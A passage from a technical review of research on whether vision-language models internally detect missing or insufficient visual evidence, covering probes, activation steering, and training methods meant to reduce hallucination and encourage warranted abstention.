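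The scores are inflated because each AUROC is the best of 37 layers, picked by its result on the test set. If a probe had learned nothing relevant, and its AUROC varied by chance from layer to layer around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the best of 37 independent layers would average about 0.82. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true inflation is probably smaller, but a best score of 0.757 is weak evidence on its own.

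The best layer also ranged from 2 to 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. In Gemma, transfer from hidden outcomes to false premises worked best at layer 1, with an AUROC of 0.909. Judging whether a video supports an answer should take more processing than a model has done by layer 1, so the Gemma probe may be detecting a surface feature that the two sets share.

Choosing the layer on a third set would remove the selection problem. The benchmark would also need scenes in which a wall hides nothing relevant, and shortened videos whose outcome is still predictable, to control for the walls and early endings.

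### Steering models towards abstention

To test whether the models use what the probes detect, the team tried activation steering. At one layer and within one set, they subtracted the average activation for answerable items from the average for unanswerable ones and scaled the result to a length of 1. While the model answered questions from another set, they added ten times this vector at every token for answerable items and subtracted it for unanswerable ones. The table shows averages over eight combinations of sets, with 50 pairs in each.

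| Share of items declined, before → after steering | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, vector added, standard prompt | 0% → 1% | 3% → 17% | 13% → 50% |
| Answerable, vector added, permissive prompt | 11% → 54% | 25% → 39% | 16% → 50% |
| Unanswerable, vector subtracted, standard prompt | 10% → 4% | 47% → 40% | 41% → 35% |
| Unanswerable, vector subtracted, permissive prompt | 67% → 32% | 78% → 70% | 52% → 34% |

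Under the standard prompt, steering could push Qwen3-VL-8B towards answering but not towards abstaining. The vectors computed under the two prompts pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.97. The team infers that the signal is present under both prompts, but that the standard prompt stops it from affecting the output. This "gate" is only partial in Gemma and is absent in LLaVA, where the vector raised abstention to 50% under either prompt.

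Qwen's 54% is an average over eight combinations with very different results. Four reached 90% or more, one reached 48%, and three stayed at 4% or below. The vector from hidden outcomes raised abstention on answerable early-ending items from 18% to 90%, but the vector from early endings raised it on answerable hidden-outcome items only from 0% to 2%. The two vectors were equally long, so the effect can't come from just any disturbance of that size to the activations. The difference between the two kinds of vector was similar in Gemma but weak in LLaVA.

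At the layer used for steering, Qwen's two vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.05. The vector that makes Qwen abstain on dice and seesaw videos therefore differs from the direction in which its activations move, on average, when those videos end early. A vector can induce abstention without representing that evidence is missing from the video. This one might represent hedging in general, as the team acknowledges.

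Every steering test in the table also pushed the model towards the wrong behaviour, either abstaining on answerable items or answering unanswerable ones. This shows that steering can control abstention, but not that the signal could help a model abstain at the right times. To test that, researchers would need to apply the same vector on both kinds of item and check whether warranted abstentions rise faster than unwarranted ones. In the comparable test on MissingBench-Verified, steering raised both correct and false reports of missing parts. *Dr. No* (2026) steers features linked to abstention in multimodal models and uses paired answerable and unanswerable questions, which suit this kind of test.

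The steering results also depend on a setup that the team later changed. Before any steering, Qwen3-VL-8B declined to answer on 76% of the sampled early-ending videos under the permissive prompt, compared with 7.8% in the later evaluation of the corrected benchmark. The later evaluation used reworded questions, fewer frames per video and full-size model weights instead of compressed ones. The team could not rerun the steering on the corrected benchmark because of a software incompatibility.

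### Is expression the bottleneck?

Pramono's team argues that models can perceive that evidence is missing but fail to say so. Results from the permissive prompt support this for the large closed models, since GPT-5 must have been able to detect hidden outcomes that it ignored under the standard prompt. But the added instruction may have triggered a check that the model doesn't otherwise run.

Written reasoning partly shows what happens without that instruction. The team sampled about 100 wrongly answered items from each model. In the three models with available reasoning traces, 17% to 24% of the traces expressed doubt that the final answer left out. Across six models, 87% to 99% of the sampled replies described events that the video did not show, such as a ball rebounding from a wall at a stated time.

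A trace isn't a full record of a model's activations, so a model could still have doubts it doesn't write down. But if models were only failing to express doubt in their answers, more of the traces should contain it. Reasoning also made Gemini 2.5 Flash abstain more, by 4 to 13 points depending on the set, but the reasoning version of the large Qwen3-VL abstained less than the non-reasoning version on several sets, although it expressed doubt more often than any other model.

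### Unedited photographs

He and Chen avoided the wall problem by using ordinary photographs. They also removed questions whose wording gave away whether they were answerable. Afterwards, a classifier given only the questions was 48.2% accurate and one given only the images was 47.6% accurate, about as good as guessing. Any probe that works on this benchmark must therefore combine the image with the question.

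They also tested whether a model checks for missing evidence only when asked to. They explicitly asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to judge whether each question was answerable, and found the direction that separated its activations for answerable and unanswerable questions. They then measured activations along this direction while the model was answering questions instead of judging them. These activations separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.900, compared with 0.920 when the model was judging.

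The signal was thus almost as strong when the model was not asked to judge whether the question could be answered. This suggests that, at least in this model, the signal is present but blocked from affecting the answer, rather than produced by a check that runs only on request. Results from eight open models are consistent with this. On average, they declined 11.4% of unanswerable questions when answering normally and rejected 78.0% when asked to judge, though when judging they also rejected 22.8% of answerable ones.

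It's less clear how general the signal is. LVLM-LP, a probing method that He and Chen compare with their own, reached an AUROC of 0.907 on their benchmark with the same model. On two other benchmarks of unanswerable questions, the trained probe reached only 0.571 and 0.556. The training set had only 1,226 examples, and Qwen models wrote and checked the questions, so the probe may have learned what those models tend to treat as unanswerable. In a manual check of 100 test examples, 93% of the annotations were correct, so bad labels are unlikely to explain most of the drop.

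A model can also respond to evidence without registering whether there is enough of it. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) erased the part of each image that was relevant to the question and measured how much the confidence of InstructBLIP, an older open model, changed. Confidence changed more than when a random area of the same size was erased, but the size of the change was almost useless for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

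### Signals that an object is absent

An absent object is different from missing evidence, but if a model's activations register the absence and it still answers "Yes", there is the same mismatch between its activations and its output.

In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) showed LLaVA-1.5 pairs of images that differ in one element, such as a dog lying in a meadow and a dog lying on a bed, and asked the same yes-or-no question about both. LLaVA was right 95.2% of the time when the correct answer was "Yes" but only 48.0% when it was "No". When the question didn't suggest an answer, as in "What is the dog lying on?", accuracy was 88.6%.

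The team then compared how individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks responded to a word such as "bed" when the image did and didn't show one. Some neurons, mostly in the middle layers, responded very differently. Setting 900 of these neurons (about 0.26% of the total) to zero lowered accuracy on the "No" questions from 48.0% to 41.5%. Doubling their activations raised it to 50.5%. The same changes to random neurons shifted accuracy by half a percentage point or less.

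These neurons have a small effect on the answer. The team chose them using only questions that LLaVA had answered correctly, so the selection doesn't show that they also respond when the model is wrong. A classifier trained on their activations gives better evidence that they do. When its output replaced LLaVA's answers, accuracy on the "No" questions rose to 77.5%, so it must have detected that the element was absent in at least 57% of the questions to which LLaVA had wrongly answered "Yes".

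The classifier also rejected more elements that were present, which lowered "Yes" accuracy to 89.5%. Sensitivity ($d'$) still rose from about 1.6 to 2.0. It also rose on POPE's adversarial questions, which the classifier had not trained on, from about 1.8 to 2.2. For the newer Qwen2-VL, $d'$ on those questions stayed at about 2.3 and overall accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.5%. Models that already answer such questions well may have much less unused signal than this method finds in LLaVA-1.5.

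In a small experiment, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy depended heavily on the form of the question. The model was shown 39 photographs without a lamp. When asked whether each photograph contained a lamp, it answered "Yes" every time. When asked to choose between a lamp and an object that was in the photograph, it chose correctly 38 times with the options in one order and 37 times in the other.

The experiment also used a Jacobian lens, which is related to the logit lens. It estimates which words a small change in a layer's activations would make more likely, immediately or later in the output. At the visual tokens, the names of objects in the photographs had a median rank of 16 among 32,000 vocabulary entries. "Lamp" had a median rank of 111 when the question mentioned it, and an absent object that the question did not mention had a median rank of 430. The logit lens gave a similar separation.

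The visual tokens therefore distinguished real objects from the suggested one while the model answered "Yes" to everything. But choosing a dog over a lamp requires only evidence of the dog, so the experiment doesn't show that the model represents the lamp's absence. A strong bias towards answering "Yes" would explain the result without any failure to recognise a perceptual limit.

### Answers that do not depend on the image

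A model could also ignore an image that is there. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations reveal this in *Mirage Probes*. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, when run without the image, said it couldn't answer. To limit clues from wording, they paired paraphrases of the same question whose replies had received different labels.

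For Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, linear probes trained on these pairs were 57% to 75% accurate on the output of a whole layer and 64% to 81% accurate on attention outputs, depending on the benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier given only the text of the replies was 45% to 67% accurate, so the activations seem to contain somewhat more information than the text. The team found no signal in the visual encoder or the connector.

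Another version of the probe was up to 98% accurate, but it used the difference between the model's activations with and without the image. The labels depend on what the model said without the image, and the probe's input included activations from that reply, so it could succeed by recognising a refusal.

The labels also don't reliably show whether the model used the image. If a model guesses "pneumonia" from the question alone and then gives the same answer after seeing it in the X-ray, the two replies will match even though the second is based on good evidence. Ben-Levi's team describe their main result as correlational, and it reveals little about whether a model registers that its evidence is insufficient.

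### Limits inside the encoder

In TRAPSBench, the limits lie in the input, because a wall or an early ending hides the evidence from any viewer. Much ordinary hallucination involves visible details that the model fails to make out. The benchmark's dice videos include some cases like this by accident. When the videos showed which face landed up, models named its colour correctly 25.5% of the time on average, compared with 16.7% for guessing among six colours, and abstained on 1.8% of these questions. Most of the time the models couldn't read the dice, so abstaining would have been sensible, but PECS would have counted it as a mistake.

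Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) come closer to this kind of limit in *HALP* because they predict errors directly. They collected 10,000 questions from six benchmarks and recorded which ones made each of eight open models hallucinate. They then trained probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers, on activations from before the first word of the reply. At the last token of the question, the probes had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven of the eight models. Probes on the visual encoder's averaged output ranged from 0.61 to 0.79.

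Something in the activations therefore predicts many errors before the model makes them, but it may not be a sign of uncertainty. About two-thirds of the questions were yes-or-no, and a model that always answers "Yes" is wrong exactly when the right answer is "No". A probe that detected absent objects would predict all of that model's errors without detecting any uncertainty.

The probes could also have learned which questions are usually hard. The team trained and tested them on different questions from the same six benchmarks, and error rates varied from about 6% to 47% between subject areas. Within each of the four types of hallucination the team distinguishes, the AUROC at the last token was between 0.71 and 0.88. The average, weighted by number of questions, was 0.81, compared with 0.87 for all types together, so differences between types seem to explain only part of the result. On questions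 about time and video, where models made the most errors, the AUROC was 0.456, slightly worse than chance.

The weaker results from probing the encoder are hard to interpret because the encoder's output doesn't depend on the question. A probe on that output can detect that an image is difficult overall, but not that the encoder has lost the detail needed to answer a particular question, such as the colour of a lampshade or the number of chairs.

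HALP also does not separate errors where the encoder lost the evidence from errors where the model failed to use it. A more precise test would first sort the errors with a tool such as VELens, then check whether the probes still predict the first kind.

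## Whether teaching models their limits reduces hallucination

If models hallucinate because they do not recognise their perceptual limits, training them to recognise those limits should reduce hallucination even when the visual encoder stays the same. Such training tests the causal claim more directly than a probe, which can only show that a signal exists. But a reduction supports the claim only if it comes from better judgement about what the model can see, because a model that simply answers less often will also make fewer false statements.

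### How training could create the fault

One possible source of hallucination is training captions that mention details the image encoder can't resolve. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's detailed training captions from lists of the objects in MSCOCO photographs. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *HallE-Control* that some of these objects are so small or well hidden that even people struggle to find them. If a caption mentions a lamp that the encoder's vectors don't capture, the model can predict the word "lamp" only from the rest of the caption and from what it can see, such as a sofa and a bookshelf. Training therefore rewards it for mentioning lamps it can't see.

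Zhai's team found some support for the idea that models hallucinate because their training captions describe details the image encoder cannot detect. In LLaVA-7B's descriptions of 100 photographs, the share of mentioned objects that were absent rose from 19.7% to 25.3% when the number of instruction examples increased from 80,000 to 158,000. With 2.4 million examples it was 23.3%, so the share did not rise steadily with more data. In a 13-billion-parameter version, raising the image size from 224 to 336 pixels lowered the share from 19.3% to 16.0%, although the descriptions named about as many objects. That result fits the caption explanation, but it equally supports the simpler view that models need better vision.

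Models could also learn to guess from how they are graded. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that when a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, "I don't know" is never the best reply, however uncertain the model is. Nine of the ten popular language-model benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, a penalty that makes $t$ the best threshold for answering. Varying $t$ also tests self-knowledge, because a model that knows how reliable it is should abstain more as $t$ rises and make fewer errors on the questions it still answers.

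The grading argument explains why a model would set its threshold for answering too low, if developers train models to do well on such benchmarks. It doesn't imply that the model lacks a signal of its uncertainty.

### Why ignoring the image can cost so little

A third possible source is training data in which every question comes with a suitable image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that such data do little to teach a model to use the image and nothing to teach it to detect an unsuitable one.

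Their first proposition compares the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in their average training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignores image}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{uses image}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

where the right side is the information that the image $V$ carries about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. Suppose that training asks whether various objects are in a photograph, that the photograph always settles the matter, and that the answer is "Yes" 99% of the time. A model that ignores the photograph and gives "Yes" a probability of 99% has an average loss of only 0.056, compared with zero for a perfect model. If half the answers were "No", ignoring the photograph would cost at least 0.69.

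How much this matters depends on the questions. Across the ten fields that Ahmed's team studied, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, so ignoring it would greatly reduce accuracy at the upper end of that range. The proposition shows only that the loss may do little to discourage models from ignoring images, not that trained models do ignore them.

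The second proposition is simpler. If the training data contain no blank or mismatched images, the loss does not depend on how the model responds to them. Ahmed and colleagues then assume, without proving it, that the model answers as if it had been shown the image that would usually accompany the question. Shown a black rectangle and asked what colour the lampshade is, it would name a typical lampshade colour.

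One of their experiments shows that ordinary training can make the fault much worse. They measured how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as though a blank or wrong image were suitable. Fine-tuning the model only on questions paired with the correct images raised this mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Part of the increase may come from learning to give short answers, which leave no room to mention a problem, since instructing the original model to answer directly also raised the rate, to 89.9%.

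### Telling discernment from caution

An intervention can lower hallucination without improving self-knowledge. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about clear photographs and gets 300 wrong. Training it to decline half of all questions at random would cut the wrong answers to about 150. Training it to decline half of the questions it would have got wrong and 5% of those it would have got right would have the same effect, but only this second kind of training requires the model to distinguish questions it is likely to get wrong from the rest.

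| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when it answers | Accuracy if forced to answer the declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 700 | 300 | 0 | 70% | – |
| Blanket caution | 350 | 150 | 500 | 70% | 70% |
| Discernment | 665 | 150 | 185 | 82% | 19% |

Both forms of training halve the number of hallucinations, but blanket caution also halves the number of right answers. It makes the model refuse regardless of whether it would have been wrong, so the answers it still gives are no more reliable than before. Kalai and colleagues note the extreme case, a model that makes no errors because it always replies "I don't know".

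Higher accuracy on the questions a model still answers doesn't by itself show that training improved its self-knowledge. The model may already have had a signal of which answers were likely to be wrong, and training may only have made it act on that signal more often. To detect a real gain, researchers need to compare sensitivity ($d'$) before and after training, or compare the trained model with the original at the same refusal rate.

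### Training on blank and wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues propose a remedy they call support completion, which adds the inputs that ordinary training leaves out. Each of 3,000 training questions appears four times, with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The model learns to answer when the image is correct and decline otherwise.

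The full method first trains the connector to match questions with their images. Support completion then trains low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights) in the language model. The visual encoder stays frozen throughout, so any improvement must come from how the model uses the encoder's output.

The method lowered the mirage rate in all 15 training runs, which covered ten models. The rates ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs. Sensitivity is calculated from the published rates by counting every reply that is not a mirage as a warranted refusal.

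| Image shown | Mirages before | Mirages after | $d'$ before | $d'$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Wrong, from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Wrong, from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The model also declined 14.8% of questions with the correct image, up from 2.6%. Its lower mirage rate for wrong images from the same field therefore seems to reflect caution alone, although the model did become far better at recognising blank images. The calculation is somewhat unfair to the trained model because the judge also accepted replies that described what a wrong image showed, so the original model got credit for some replies that were not refusals.

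Differences between training runs also suggest that lower mirage rates reflect caution. One run of InternVL3-8B reduced the mirage rate to 13.5%, and the resulting model declined 6.2% of valid questions. A second run, identical except for its random starting point, produced a model with a mirage rate of 2.9%, the lowest of all, but that model declined 44.3% of valid questions. Its sensitivity was about 2.0, compared with 2.6 for the first, so the mirage rate alone would make the less discerning model look much better.

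For Qwen, an external filter separated valid from invalid images about as well as training did. The filter used a SigLIP encoder to measure how well each image matched its question, and discarded the original model's answer when the match was poor. On the questions used for development, the filter had a mirage rate of 6.0% and rejected 25.8% of valid images, while the trained model had the same mirage rate and declined 29.2%. Training did better than the filter on most of the other models. Instructing Qwen to abstain when appropriate gave a mirage rate of 7.0% but made the model decline 38.0% of valid images.

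How many correct answers the model loses by learning to refuse depends on the comparison. On the held-out test, Qwen's accuracy with the correct image was 47.0% before training and between 45.7% and 52.6% afterwards. Unnecessary refusals rose, but the training also included correct answers to similar questions, which improved the model in other ways. In a smaller experiment without the connector stage, training on the correct images alone raised accuracy from 49.0% to 56.2%, while training on all four kinds of image raised it only to 51.8%, so the refusals lowered accuracy by about four points.

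The same experiment shows how specific the lesson was.

| Examples used for training | Mirages, blank | Mirages, wrong image from same field | Unnecessary refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 1.6% |
| Correct images | 100% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Correct and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17.0% | 22.2% |

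Training the model to decline blank images did not teach it to decline wrong ones, and training it to decline unanswerable questions did not teach it to decline either kind of image. If training had given the model a general sense of when its evidence was insufficient, what it learned should have transferred better between these cases. The training did transfer to new subject matter. When the team left one field out of training, the average mirage rate on that field was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for the version trained on all ten fields.

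Most hallucinations occur when the image is suitable, and the training had no clear effect on these. The score on HallusionBench, a benchmark that tests whether answers depend on what the image shows, went from 56.2% to 56.7%. The confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 4.3, so a modest benefit remains possible. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that learning to reject unsuitable images also stops a model from inventing details in suitable ones.

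One test, which blurred valid images, came closer to an ordinary perceptual limit. As the blur increased, the trained Qwen model's refusal rate rose from 29.2% to 63.0%, although its training had not singled out blurred images as a reason to decline. This suggests some sensitivity to missing detail. However, a heavily blurred picture also looks more like a blank one, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model declined the specific questions it would have got wrong because of the blur.

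### Ranking "I don't know" above a wrong answer

Research on low-level vision, which covers features such as blur, noise and lighting, tests models' self-knowledge on questions that can be answered from the photograph. *Explore the Hallucination on Low-level Perception for MLLMs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces QL-Bench, a benchmark built from 2,990 single images and 1,999 image pairs. Each question has an "I don't know" option, and the scoring follows MM-SAP.

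The 15 models tested rarely declined to answer. On single images, GPT-4o answered 66.9% of the questions correctly and made warranted refusals on 2.4%. Several models never chose "I don't know" on yes-or-no questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro made warranted refusals on 5.5% of questions about single images and 20.8% of questions about pairs of images, where it also answered fewer correctly.

The 2025 training method from Sun and colleagues uses about 200,000 questions. Each has three replies, with the right answer ranked first, "I don't know" second and a wrong answer last. To create the wrong answers, the team hid parts of the right ones and had a model fill the gaps without seeing the image. The training therefore rewards honest refusals and discourages plausible guesses based on text alone. The counts below, for the single-image questions, are derived from the published percentages.

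| | Right | Wrong | Warranted refusals | Other refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2,177 | 786 | 19 | 8 |
| After training | 2,431 | 300 | 203 | 56 |

Wrong answers fell by 486, while right answers rose by 254 and refusals by 232, so slightly more than half of the improvement came from more right answers rather than more refusals. The trained model also mostly refused questions it would have got wrong. When it had to answer them, it got only 22% right, compared with 89% of the questions it had chosen to answer. Sensitivity rose from about 0.7 to 1.8, although the first figure is based on only 27 refusals.

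This gain on answerable questions is larger than the one from support completion, but it doesn't isolate the effect of self-knowledge because the model received visual input beyond the encoder's output. Sun's team added two networks to the model, one that picks out salient regions and one that assesses image quality. Removing either one lowered the share of correct answers from 81.3% to about 78%, and the team did not test a version without both.

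The model also went through ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers before it learned the ranking. Without that step, it answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 72.8% for the untrained model, and made warranted refusals on 3.6%. Training on the ranking alone therefore did more to teach the model to decline than to answer.

### Training on what a model does not know

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, kept the encoder fixed but studied limits in world knowledge rather than perception. They selected clear photographs with questions such as where a landmark is. The team asked LLaVA-1.5-7B each question ten times and labelled it "known" if at least seven answers were right. They then trained adapters in the language model to answer the known questions and decline the rest. Of the 3,000 test questions,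 40% were unknown.

Plain fine-tuning raised warranted refusals from 1.8% to 32.7% of all questions, but right answers fell from 45.8% to 34.4%. The fine-tuned model declined 82% of the unknown questions. If it had declined 82% of all questions at random, right answers would have fallen to about 8%, so it had learned to tell many known questions from unknown ones.

ORPO, a method that also trains the model to prefer the better of two replies, kept right answers at 45.9% while raising warranted refusals to 14.1%. However, the model still declined only about a third of the unknown questions.

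These results show that a model can learn some of its limits without any change to its encoder. They don't show that it can learn to recognise what it fails to see, because the team removed questions with unclear images. In a side test on blurred or obscured photographs taken by blind people, refusals rose from 84.3% to 95.6% after plain fine-tuning. That test included only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

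How well models learn to refuse may also depend on the kind of hallucination. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained text-only models to decline questions that had made them hallucinate. LLaMA then declined 82% of new cases for one kind of hallucination, but the training generalised poorly to another kind, whose internal representations varied more from case to case.

### Removing unseen details from captions

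If captions teach models to describe what they can't see, then removing those details should help without any need for refusals. Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, tested this with a method called KnowAda, which adapts training captions to a particular model:

1. A language model turns each caption into questions, such as how many limousines are parked under a monorail.
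2. The multimodal model answers each question several times.
3. If more than 20% of its answers to a question are wrong, the method treats that detail as unknown.
4. Another language model edits the unknown details out of the caption, so that "three limousines" might become "vehicles".

The team then fine-tuned models on the edited captions and had them describe new, ordinary photographs. For LLaVA-7B, the share of statements that contradicted a human-written description fell from 47.2% to 33.7%. Human judges who compared a sample of the statements with the images found a similar improvement, from 33.4% to 17.1%. But the average description also shrank from 109 words to 55, and the share of details from the human-written description that it correctly included fell from 33.7% to 25.8%.

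To find out whether it mattered which details they removed, Yanuka and colleagues also trained LLaVA on captions that had lost details at random.

| Training captions | Contradicted statements | Reference details included | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.2% | 33.7% | 109 words |
| Random details removed | 34.7% | 23.9% | 55 words |
| Unknown details removed | 33.7% | 25.8% | 55 words |

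Random removal achieved 12.5 of the 13.5 points of improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from shorter descriptions, probably because a model that writes less keeps to the most obvious things in the picture. Matching the captions to what the model could perceive added one point and slightly more correct detail. The model mostly became more cautious in general, and only slightly better at judging what it could perceive.

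Zhai and colleagues marked doubtful objects instead of removing them. They ran a separate object detector on the training photographs and put brackets around any object in a caption that the detector had missed. After being fine-tuned on these captions, LLaVA-7B put brackets around some of the objects in its own descriptions. Of the bracketed objects, 63.9% were absent from the photograph, compared with 17.1% of the unbracketed ones.

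The published figures imply that each description still contained about 2.4 invented objects, the same as before. The model put brackets around 45% of these and 9% of the real objects, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.2. The team reports that hallucination fell from 25.3% to 14.0%, but the second figure matches a count that leaves out invented objects in brackets. The training taught the model to signal doubt about many of its inventions but didn't make it invent fewer. This is still an improvement for users who know what the brackets mean.

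Their other method did reduce hallucinations. They froze all of LLaVA and trained a single added layer whose strength a user can adjust. At one end of the scale, the layer learned from captions that mentioned only objects the detector had found, and at the other end from captions that also included objects the detector had missed.

With the 7-billion-parameter model set to the stricter end, the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image fell from 25.3% to 20.9%. The descriptions mentioned about one fewer object on average but covered about the same share of the objects actually present (33.9%, compared with 33.6% before). The larger model's rate fell from 16.0% to 6.4%, again with no loss of coverage. However, its training captions included the brackets, so that figure may also leave out invented objects that the model put in brackets.

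The smaller model's result comes closest to what the self-knowledge account predicts. The model hallucinated less on ordinary photographs even though its encoder was frozen, and its descriptions were no less complete. But the result rests on 100 photographs, and the added layer may have made the model guess less from context without making it any better at judging what it could see.
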